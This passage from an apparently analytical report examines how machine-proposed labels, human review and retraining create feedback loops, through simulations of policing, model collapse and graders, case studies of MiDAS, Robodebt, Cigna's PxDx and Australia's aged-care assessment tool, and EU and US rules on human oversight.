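Researchers call this the selective labels problem, which *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes for bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge released that defendant, so the records don't show whether the others would have appeared. The paper's method, contraction, relies on differences in leniency between judges. It starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judge released and removes those the model scores as riskiest until the release rate matches that of a stricter judge. It then compares the failure rate among the remaining defendants with the rate among those the stricter judge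 released.

An office could use the same idea if its teams had different review thresholds. If the teams received similar items, the records of a team that reviewed 40% of its labels could show what a 20% threshold would have missed. No team's records would reveal errors in items that all the teams accepted without review.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes filling in some missing labels with the experts' decision where experts consistently make the same one. This is risky in staged review, where reviewers may agree only because they all saw the same machine label.

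### Urns, police patrols and review queues

A related problem arises when past corrections decide where reviewers look next. The clearest model comes from policing. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied software that sends officers to areas with many recorded crimes. They represented the records of two areas as red and black balls in an urn, and each day worked as follows:

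1. Draw a ball at random. Its colour decides which area the officer visits.
2. Return the ball to the urn.
3. If the officer discovers a crime, add another ball of the same colour.

The proportion of red balls is the software's estimate of how crime divides between the areas. If the true rates are equal, the proportion settles at a random value that depends on the starting balls, so the estimate does not converge to an even split. If the rates are 10% and 11%, the proportion eventually reaches 100% for the second area, which should get only 52% of the visits.

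Starting from equal numbers of balls, reaching even a 90–10 split would take roughly ten billion times as many records as at the start. Deleting old records speeds this up, because each new record then counts for more. Ensign and colleagues ran a simulation using estimates of drug use in Oakland, California, in which every ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each day. Within 1,000 simulated days, nearly every patrol was going to an area that should have received 57% of them.

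Crimes that residents report reduce the distortion because the reports come in regardless of where the police go. When reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, the formula puts that area's long-run share at about 60%, close to the right answer.

The remedy is to discount discoveries from places that the police visit often. Before adding a ball, the software draws a second one and adds the new ball only if the two colours differ. Suppose both areas have a 10% crime rate, and 90 of 100 visits go to the first. Officers discover nine crimes there and one in the second area. The software drops 90% of the first area's records and 10% of the second's, which leaves an average of 0.9 for each. Dividing each count by the share of visits has the same effect without discarding records, since 9 / 0.9 and 1 / 0.1 are both 10. In the simulations, the correction brought the patrols close to the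 right proportions. It also worked on PredPol, a commercial policing program, without changes to the program, though the results stayed noisy.

Review queues behave like the urn when an office divides its reviewers' time according to the number of corrections recorded. Suppose it checks 100 labels a day from two subjects with error rates of 10% and 20%, and gives old corrections less and less weight, as in the simulation. After about a year, the second subject would get 90% of the reviews, although it has 67% of the errors. With error rates of 10% and 11%, that split would take more than six years. The office knows how many labels it reviewed in each subject, so it can easily avoid the problem by dividing corrections by reviews.

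Ensign and colleagues assumed that officers discover crimes at the true rate, but reviewers catch some errors more easily than others. If 10% of labels are wrong in each of two subjects, and reviewers catch 82% of the errors in one and 31% in the other, 73% of the reviews would still go to the subject whose errors are easier to catch, even after the adjustment. The adjustment also divides by the chance of review, so it cannot be used for items that had no chance of review, such as confident labels under triage. It needs at least a small random sample from every part of the collection.

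### Training on filtered machine output

Language models increasingly learn from text and labels that earlier models produced. If nobody filters this material, quality can fall with each generation, which is called model collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) distinguishes an early stage, in which models lose rare cases, from a later one, in which their output becomes narrow and repetitive. It also cites a proof that as little as 0.1% of machine-made data can halt progress, and a complaint that researchers use the term for several failures. The early stage would be a particular concern for labelling systems, because rare categories already have few examples.

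*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) mathematically analyses repeated retraining on answers that a verifier has accepted. The verifier, which could be a person or a better model, accepts an answer if it is close enough to what the verifier believes. In this analysis, one round of filtering can make the next model more accurate by removing erratic answers. Over many rounds, the model moves towards the verifier's beliefs, whether or not they are true. A stricter verifier speeds this up but doesn't change where the model ends up.

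The model can therefore improve at first and then get worse. Suppose a model rates the politeness of one kind of email, and the right rating is 3.0. The reviewers believe it is 3.4, the model starts at 2.5, and each round of retraining closes 30% of the remaining gap between the model's rating and the reviewers' rating. The model's rating rises from 2.5 to 2.77, 2.96, 3.09 and 3.18, and eventually approaches 3.4. Its error falls from 0.5 to 0.04 after two rounds, then grows toward 0.4. An office that tested only the first two rounds would expect further gains.

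Yi and colleagues also tested this on a small model that generates images of handwritten digits. They trained it on 500 real images, then retrained it 40 times on the 10% of its own output that a verifier rated most realistic. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, the final model scored 21.2 on a measure of image quality where lower is better, close to the 17.6 of a model trained directly on all 60,000 images. With weaker verifiers, quality levelled off early or declined. In a test on news summaries, scores rose and then levelled off, but the verifier compared each summary with one written by a person, and an office with unlabelled documents doesn't have such references.

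Even a perfect verifier can be too strict. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, studied a verifier that accepts any answer within a set tolerance of the right one. When retraining updated only part of the model, a common way to save computing time, tightening the tolerance first reduced the error and then increased it, because fewer examples passed. The examples that pass can also be unrepresentative. If a model's systematic error is larger than the random variation in its answers, the verifier mostly accepts cases that the model already handles well. Rejecting labels in staged review has the same weakness, because it cannot supply right answers that the model never gives.

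The most optimistic result concerns data from outside the loop. *Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) analyses a method in which a model makes several attempts at each question, a quality check keeps the good answers, and an outside source answers the questions that the model keeps getting wrong. Even if the outside source is right on only 10% of the questions it receives, the theorem guarantees about 95% correct answers on 10,000 questions after 58 rounds, with 174 attempts per question in each round. Experiments also showed that concentrating labelling on the hardest questions worked better.

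This guarantee depends on a quality check that is never wrong. Software can provide such a check for arithmetic and some programming tasks. For a theme in an interview or a heading on an article, the check is usually a reviewer, who may approve a wrong label. Amin and colleagues leave uncertain checks to later research.

### When the labels train a grader

Developers often use a second model, called a grader or reward model, to judge a language model's answers during training. Amin and colleagues describe one such method, ReST, in which a model produces many answers and a grader trained on human preferences ranks and filters them before the next round. If the grader was trained on machine judgments that people had approved, errors in those judgments can pass to the grader and then to the language model.

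Suppose a model grades answers for accuracy and always passes those with an invented but plausible citation. Reviewers check its grades and correct 31% of these mistakes. A new grader that learns the majority label will pass every such answer, because 69% of them are still labeled as passes. It may then judge millions of answers that no person sees, compared with perhaps a few thousand on which the reviewers made their mistakes. A language model trained on the answers it passes will learn that invented citations are acceptable.

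A more powerful grader doesn't necessarily choose better training data. When Feng and colleagues had Llama 2 and Llama 3 select from summaries written by Llama 2, the newer Llama 3 chose worse training data. In another test, on a matrix problem, the best of a model's 50 candidate answers was right 60% of the time, but the one it rated highest was right only 19% of the time.

Some developers leave people out of the labelling altogether. *No Second Run* (2026) describes the training of a language model with about 30 billion parameters. The team built small classifiers to sort the training text, for example by whether it contained advertising. A researcher defined each task, and a strong model labelled the training and test examples. The paper acknowledges that the test scores measure agreement with that model, not with human judgment. The tests were still useful, because they showed that the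 second version of each of the three classifiers the paper reports was worse than the first.

Such tests cannot detect errors that come from the strong model. If that model mislabels 10% of the texts, a classifier that copies it perfectly scores 100%, while a classifier that is always right scores 90%. Having reviewers approve the test labels would help only partly, because people tend to adopt the model's labels, as they did in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment.

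### Safeguards for training data and what they cost

Random samples labelled blind for audits can also protect training data if they include items that triage would accept, because every confident error then has some chance of being found. An office that handles 10,000 articles a day and samples 1% would need 100 extra labels a day, which would take an hour and forty minutes at a minute each.

The blind sample is better for detecting repeated errors than for correcting them through retraining. If a repeated error affects 0.5% of articles, the office stores 1,000 such errors in 20 working days, and the blind sample includes about 10 of them. If all ten blind labels contradict the stored labels, something is clearly wrong, but ten correct labels won't change what a majority model learns. To change that, the office has to relabel the affected articles, remove them, or give each blind label a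 weight of 100. The weighting makes training less stable.

Adam and colleagues (2022) suggest that hospitals record the doctor's opinion before and immediately after the prediction appears, for a random fraction of patients, because doing this for everyone would disrupt the work too much. Comparing the two records shows how much the prediction changed the doctor's mind.

For each label, the office records whether a machine proposed it, which version did so, and whether a person accepted it, changed it or labelled the item without seeing the machine's suggestion. Storing this costs almost nothing, but the office has to start before the first retraining because the machine's errors are hard to find afterwards. Adam and colleagues tested three automatic methods for finding wrong labels in data on incomes and credit risk. On the income data, all three found random errors better than chance but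 had more trouble with errors that came from the model. On the credit data, none found the model's errors better than chance.

The office can use the record to leave suspect labels out of training, but the main drawback is that this also removes correct labels. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) found that the best remedy was to drop every new case that the model had flagged as a likely death. If 100 of 1,000 patients die and the model flags 70 of them along with 180 survivors, the new training data would keep only 30 deaths. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, 2025) likewise suggests removing outcomes that the model's use may have affected.

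People label a held-out test set independently, and nobody uses it to train a model, choose settings or give a model examples. Labeling it takes expert time, and each label in it is one fewer for training. The set has to be large enough to show errors in small groups. If a pattern makes up 1% of items, a test set of 1,000 has about ten examples of it, and a model that relearns the error on that pattern loses only one point of overall accuracy.

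In one of the 2020 simulations, a measure of how well the model ranked patients by risk stayed stable through 50 updates while the false-alarm rate kept rising, because the scores of healthy patients drifted upwards until many crossed the threshold. A labelling office should therefore check the errors in each category at the threshold it uses.

The office keeps the previous model, its exact training data and its settings so that it can return to them if tests show a decline. This takes storage and requires someone with the authority to reverse an update. The 2020 simulations compared a model trained once on early records with one that hospitals updated every year. The unchanged model did worse when the new labels were clean, but better when the model's false alarms had corrupted them. Returning to an old model is therefore a reasonable emergency measure, but the old model becomes less accurate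 as the data change. The office also has to remove the labels that the faulty model produced, or the next retraining will bring the errors back.

### What the simulations leave out

Labelling rules change, but most simulations assume they don't. Suppose an office redefines a category, making 5,000 stored labels wrong. If 50 new examples arrive each day and reviewers label all of them correctly, a majority model would need 100 days to learn the new rule. Old human labels normally protect against the model's errors, but here they slow the correction. The office has to relabel them or leave them out of training, so the record for each label should also include the version of the guidelines that applied.

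Staff turnover can lower an office's correction rate below the majority threshold. If experienced reviewers correct 60% of a repeated error and new ones 30%, a team that is half new corrects 45%. Retraining on that team's labels would preserve an error that retraining on a fully experienced team's labels would have removed. New reviewers may also learn the categories partly from stored labels, including the wrong ones, but none of these models include this.

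Changes in the data make it harder to choose safeguards. The 2020 simulations used hospital records from more than two decades, during which the hospital replaced its record system. Earlier research on the same data had found that retraining on only the past year's records adapted best to the new system, but this became one of the worst methods when the model's errors fed back into the labels. An office that sees accuracy fall may not know whether the data has changed or the model's errors have entered the labels, and the remedies conflict.

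The simulations also treat reviewers' behaviour very simply. The 2020 study included one adjustment, in which doctors trusted the model less as its false-alarm rate rose. This slowed the decline for one type of model but not for another. The adjustment assumed that doctors knew the true rate, which real reviewers could learn only from clean test labels. What reviewers have learned about where one version tended to fail may also no longer apply after an update. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) discusses this problem as "update opacity".

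## Deployed systems: case reports and the rules on human review

Official inquiries and court records describe reviewers who, unlike simulated ones, have managers and targets to meet. Most of these records concern public benefits and health insurance, where a machine label such as "fraud" or "not medically necessary" costs someone money and gives that person a reason to complain or sue. Several of the systems apply fixed rules instead of learning from data, but human review can fail in the same ways with either kind of software.

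In some cases, nobody reviewed the label. In others, the reviewer lacked the time or evidence to judge it, or the authority to reject it. In a few, people relied on a stored record that nobody had rechecked.

### Findings that nobody reviewed

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud. The software decided many cases on its own, including the penalty, and passed others to an investigator. The agency later rechecked both groups, which allows a rare comparison between automatic findings and those that a person had handled.

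Associated Press (2017) reported the first results in January, and the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published the others in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) and *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Fraud findings | Number rechecked | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone, first results (January) | 22,427 | 93% |
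| Software alone, final results (August) | 40,195 | 85% |
| Staff involved, interim results (May) | 14,454 | 48% |
| Staff involved, final results (August) | 22,589 | 44% |

Later accounts often quote the 93%. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024), for example, gives it alongside a total of about 40,000 people wrongly accused. But the 93% figure covers only the first 22,427 findings, and the rate for all the findings that the software made alone was 85%. The agency's count of cases with staff involvement also changed, from about 28,000 in May to 22,589 in August, and the agency did not explain the difference.

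Some people still owed money after a reversal. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, people in most of the reversed cases had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. Payroll records can reveal an overpayment, but not whether the person intended fraud.

The gap between 85% and 44% suggests that investigators helped, but it doesn't measure how much. The cases sent to investigators may have been stronger from the start. The 22,589 findings also exclude everyone investigators cleared, because those cases left no fraud finding to recheck. If 85% of the software's suspicions in this group were wrong too, and investigators never cleared a guilty person, there would have been some 84,000 referrals, and investigators would have had to clear about 86% of the wrong ones to bring the rate down to 44%. The agency's announcements don't include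 the number of people cleared, so the share of wrong suspicions that investigators actually caught is unknown.

Many of the errors that investigators left in place came from how the agency calculated wages. The agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter in 72% of the reversals it reported in May. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter and then lost their job would appear to have earned $500 in each of its 13 weeks, including the weeks for which they claimed benefits. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this practice. An investigator who applied the same rule as the software would reach the same wrong answer, however carefully they read the file. Without those reversals, the rate among the 14,454 cases would have been about 13%.

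Some of the reversed findings may have been right, because the agency dropped any finding based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers often didn't. In another 15% of the reversals, staff contacted the claimant and learned something new, which an investigator could perhaps have done the first time.

Since August 2015, only trained staff have made fraud findings. The agency set out to refund more than $20.8 million, and the people who sued received a $20 million settlement later.

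Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar arithmetical mistake with less human involvement. It looked for people who had under-reported their earnings while receiving social security. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how software divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly among 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to prove otherwise and demanded repayment if they couldn't.

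Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged people's annual income evenly across fortnights. Someone who earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and correctly reported nothing for the other half would therefore appear to have hidden A$500 in every fortnight on benefits. According to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*, the scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people.

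It was a compliance officer's job to investigate such discrepancies and contact the people involved. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) quotes the finding of the Royal Commission into the scheme that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating the debts and notifying people of them. A person contesting a debt might need payslips from years before. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Commission's view that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm.

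Restoring the officers would have helped only if they had been free to check the average and find the mistake, for example by phoning an employer to ask for the fortnightly pay. Officers instructed to apply the average would have repeated the mistake, as Michigan's investigators did.

Outside oversight also failed to stop the scheme. In April 2017, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, and that another had misled colleagues in 2015 who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet. It referred neither official for prosecution because too little of the evidence was admissible in a criminal trial. The scheme continued until after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September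 2019 that aspects of the averaging did not comply with the law.

### Approval at 1.2 seconds a claim

In many US states, a company doctor must review a health insurance claim before the insurer denies it on medical grounds. At Cigna, one of the largest insurers, this review often consisted only of an electronic signature on a batch of claims, according to a 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum.

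For Cigna's PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) system, staff listed the illnesses for which each test was acceptable. Software compared relevant claims with the list and marked mismatches for denial, and a doctor then signed them off. Company records showed that doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At one minute per claim, the reviews would have taken 5,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for about 16 doctors. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months.

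More time would not have been enough for Cigna's doctors to review claims properly, because they did not open the patient's file. Former Cigna doctors said the claims lacked even basic information such as race and gender. One patient's $350 blood test confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay for it. A second company doctor upheld the refusal because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read the records and decided the test had been justified, and Cigna paid.

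The arrangement also made refusals cheaper. Processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had paid many small claims instead. It added a nerve test to the list after estimating that this would let it refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously covered and save about $2.4 million, or $135 a claim.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and it denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also said that nobody went without care, since the reviews happened after treatment. In a later statement, quoted in Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, the company added that only "a small subset" of services go through PxDx.

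An average of 1.2 seconds per claim is strong evidence that doctors weren't judging claims individually, but it doesn't show how many denials were wrong. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed the system, said it identified claims that Cigna had a right to refuse. ProPublica found no figures on how many claims the system approved, so the share it refused is unknown.

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025, the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) from the US District Court for the Eastern District of California narrowed the case. Cigna had submitted a sworn statement that the claims of three of the six plaintiffs had never gone through PxDx, and the plaintiffs had no evidence to the contrary, so those three could not pursue the parts of the suit that concerned the system. The judge also dismissed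 the claims for unpaid benefits because, as Courthouse News reported, the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment.

The judge allowed the most important part of the suit to proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true. The plans promised that a medical director would decide questions of medical necessity. He held that reading this to mean only that "a medical director pushes the button" conflicts with the plain language of the plan. Cigna (2025) has since denied in its formal answer that PxDx is an "algorithm".

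One more plaintiff left the case in August 2026, leaving two, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides proposed to finish their arguments by March 2027 on whether the two can represent other patients. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar class action is under way in Connecticut.

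### Assessors who cannot refuse the result

Since November 2025, the Integrated Assessment Tool has determined how much government-funded home care older Australians receive. A trained assessor visits or telephones and records the person's health, mobility and circumstances. One algorithm then sets the level of funding, and another sets the person's priority in the queue. The assessor has the time and evidence to check these results but can't change them.

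According to Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, early guidance promised assessors an override, but the Australian Department of Health removed it before launch. An internal email in the department's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) explains that human "assessment delegates" decide the classification but must follow the method that the rules prescribe. In practice, they can only confirm the algorithm's answer.

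Complaints rose quickly. The department received 989 requests for review between November and early June, compared with 170 in the whole of the previous financial year, so the monthly rate was about ten times as high. It had finalised 606 of them:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision upheld | 92 |
| Decision changed or set aside | 132 |
| Withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Not accounted for in the published figures | 65 |

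Of the 224 decisions the department either upheld or changed, it changed 59%. People who are happy with their result don't ask for a review, so this doesn't mean the algorithm is wrong 59% of the time.

After an investigation, the Ombudsman in October 2026 called the way the department had introduced the system "unreasonable". He recommended changing the law so that assessors can override the algorithm, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. A Senate committee has also called for an override, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically sound, as Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* points out, so nobody yet knows whether assessors' judgments would be more accurate. The government has promised an independent review in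 the first half of 2027.

For complex cases, the government has added a way to escalate a result that doesn't seem to match the person's needs. Assessors can then change the information that goes into the tool, but the algorithm still decides. This could make the records less accurate, because an assessor who believes that someone needs more help has a reason to describe them as frailer than they are. If assessors could override the result, they could keep the answers accurate and record their disagreement, which would also show the department where its algorithm fails.

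### Old records in new decisions

A label that was correct when stored can be wrong by the time someone relies on it. One possible example is the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed about 120 children during the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, according to *Newsweek* in November 2026. The US military was using Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from Palantir, which says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as *Outlook India* reported in September 2026. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, and the cause remains in dispute. If outdated intelligence was the cause, checking the software's output against the same stored record would not have revealed the error.

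Records can also mislead without being out of date. In Robodebt, the tax office's yearly totals might be accurate, and they became misleading only when the department used them to work out fortnightly pay. The department also went back to the 2010–11 tax year, for which many people would no longer have payslips. In Michigan, the software ruled on cases from as early as 2007, according to Government Technology, and some of these older cases relied on data converted from an earlier system. It is not known whether the conversion caused any wrong findings.

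### What override and appeal rates reveal

All these cases became public because something went wrong. A fraud system whose investigators clear innocent people does not prompt an inquiry, so case reports show how review fails but not how often. Estimating the failure rate would require routine figures from systems that have drawn no complaints, and organisations publish few such figures.

Published override rates are hard to interpret. A 2% override rate could mean that the software is wrong 2% of the time and reviewers catch every error, or that it is wrong 10% of the time and they catch a fifth of its errors. Only a blind sample or planted errors can distinguish these cases.

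Appeal rates have the opposite problem, because the people who appeal are not representative. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 decisions are wrong, and 15% of the people with a wrong decision appeal, compared with 2% of the others. That produces 330 appeals. If the appeal body always decides correctly, it overturns 150 of them, or 45%, although the true error rate is 10%. The other 850 wrong decisions stand. An organisation that got 45% of its decisions wrong would report the same overturn rate if all its customers were equally likely to appeal.

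Few people appeal. Cigna expected 5% of people to contest a PxDx denial. In Michigan, appeals settled 4,955 of the fraud cases from the MiDAS period, about 7% of the total. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or modified 41% of the agency decisions they reviewed, many of which had nothing to do with fraud. The agency reversed a similar share, 44%, when it rechecked the investigators' findings, but the two groups of cases are too different for the similarity to mean much.

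Online platforms publish the largest sets of such figures, and one of these sets comes close to a natural experiment. When the pandemic reduced its human review capacity in spring 2020, YouTube let software remove more videos without human review. It removed more than 11 million videos in the second quarter, nearly twice as many as in the first. *Responsible Policy Enforcement During Covid-19* (2020) reports that users appealed fewer than 3% of removals and that YouTube restored half of the appealed videos, up from 25% in the first quarter.

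Removing human review therefore seems to have made wrong removals more common, but YouTube had also deliberately widened the range of videos it removed, and the figures cannot separate the two effects. They also leave out videos that broke the rules and stayed up, because nobody appeals a decision to leave a video up. The Michigan recheck has the same gap, since it covered only people the agency had accused, not those it had missed.

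### Laws that require a human reviewer

The best-known rule on human review is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. It requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In principle, this would rule out an assessor who cannot refuse the result. But Article 14 sets no minimum time for a decision, and awareness of automation bias may not change much, since a warning hardly helped the Missouri school analysts.

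The Act is stricter about software that identifies people from their faces or other biometric data. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. This is closer to independent verification than anything else in Article 14, although both people may see the proposed match.

None of these duties applies yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them in July 2026, as *The National Law Review* reported that month. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring and decisions about public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, the Act might not cover some of the worst cases, because its recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written by people. Robodebt's averaging would probably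 be excluded, and PxDx's list might be too.

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented, but even then the person can usually demand human intervention and contest the decision.

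A person's signature at the end may not be enough to make a decision human. The EU's Court of Justice addressed part of this question in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave them a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the borrower could not have held SCHUFA responsible for the decision, and the lender could not have explained the score.

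The ruling makes it harder to avoid the law by adding a human reviewer after the software. In a system where reviewers accept nearly every machine label, the label may count as the decision. But the Court didn't say how often a reviewer must disagree, or how long they must look, before the software's influence no longer counts as strong. European data protection regulators say in their guidance that human involvement must be more than token and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. A lender whose staff follow a good score in 97% of cases could still have trouble showing that they would depart from a bad one.

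US states have written narrower rules, mostly for health insurance. The plaintiffs in the Cigna case rely on a California law that allows only licensed professionals who are competent to judge the clinical issues to deny care on medical grounds. SB 1120, an amendment in force since January 2025, bars artificial intelligence, algorithms and other software tools from denying, delaying or changing care on those grounds. The wording is broad enough to cover a simple list like PxDx, regardless of how Cigna describes it.

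Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in mid-2026, targets batch approval more directly. Before an insurer denies a claim as not medically necessary, its medical director must review that denial individually and exercise independent medical judgment, without relying solely on a recommendation from any other source. Signing 50 denials in ten seconds would be hard to reconcile with that. The law sets no minimum review time, but an insurer's own records could provide evidence of batch approval. Cigna, for instance, sent its doctors monthly scorecards of how many PxDx cases they had cleared.

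However, federal law generally prevents state insurance laws from applying to health plans in which the employer pays workers' medical claims itself, and these plans cover most Americans who have insurance through work.

### Whether the rules are worth keeping

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that call for such oversight. Some prohibited decisions made solely by software, some required that officials be free to depart from the software's advice, and some required "meaningful" human involvement. Green found evidence suggesting that people cannot do the job the policies give them. He also found that they make it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems, and for agencies and vendors to shift the blame to front-line staff, because the policies offer a safeguard that doesn't work.

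TechTarget's *Humans in the loop won't prevent AI disasters, experts say* reports a similar point from Alexandra Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group. She warned at a workshop that the human in the loop could become a "fig leaf" that keeps companies from being held accountable for how they design their tools.

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public, or a body accountable to it, would review that case before the agency could go ahead. Robodebt might have failed the first step, since the department's own lawyers had doubts about averaging in 2014. But it might also have passed, because officials left those doubts out of what they told Cabinet and could have done the same in a public justification.

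Green's first objection holds for the average reviewer but is too strong as a general rule. Reviewers in the emissions experiment caught most plain copying errors but missed most values that broke a rule. A law requiring review will therefore do more good where the typical error is a visible slip than where it is a misapplied definition. Michigan's investigators fit this pattern if the cases they received resembled the others.

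There is also a practical reason to keep the rules even if reviewers do poor work. The suit against Cigna got past the motion to dismiss because the insurance plans promised a medical director's decision, and the plaintiffs could contrast that promise with the 1.2-second reviews. Without such a promise or a law, they would have had to show, test by test, that the list itself was wrong. Requiring human review also means that someone has the power to correct an individual case, which the home-care assessors lack.

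The second objection is harder to answer. A review requirement does harm if it replaces testing of the software, and nothing in the cases suggests that agencies kept testing once a person was nominally in charge. To address this, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended supplementing the human check with a clear route to review for anyone affected, a plain-language explanation on the department's website, published business rules that independent experts can examine, and a body with the power to audit automated decisions. Of these, published rules would probably have ended Robodebt soonest, because anyone who had worked irregular hours could have spotted the averaging.

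Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues for testing the reviewers as well. He reports from his own research that people who had come to rely on a system that gave direct answers later missed even obvious errors. A test in the first week would miss this decline, so he recommends checking whether staff can still detect failures after long exposure, and monitoring for the decline after launch. The commentary on Mondaq adds that permission to reject an output is of little use to a reviewer who must clear several hundred items by the end of the day.

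None of the laws described here requires an organisation to measure how many wrong labels its reviewers catch. Michigan's first figures exist because a member of Congress, Sander Levin, asked for the inquiry.
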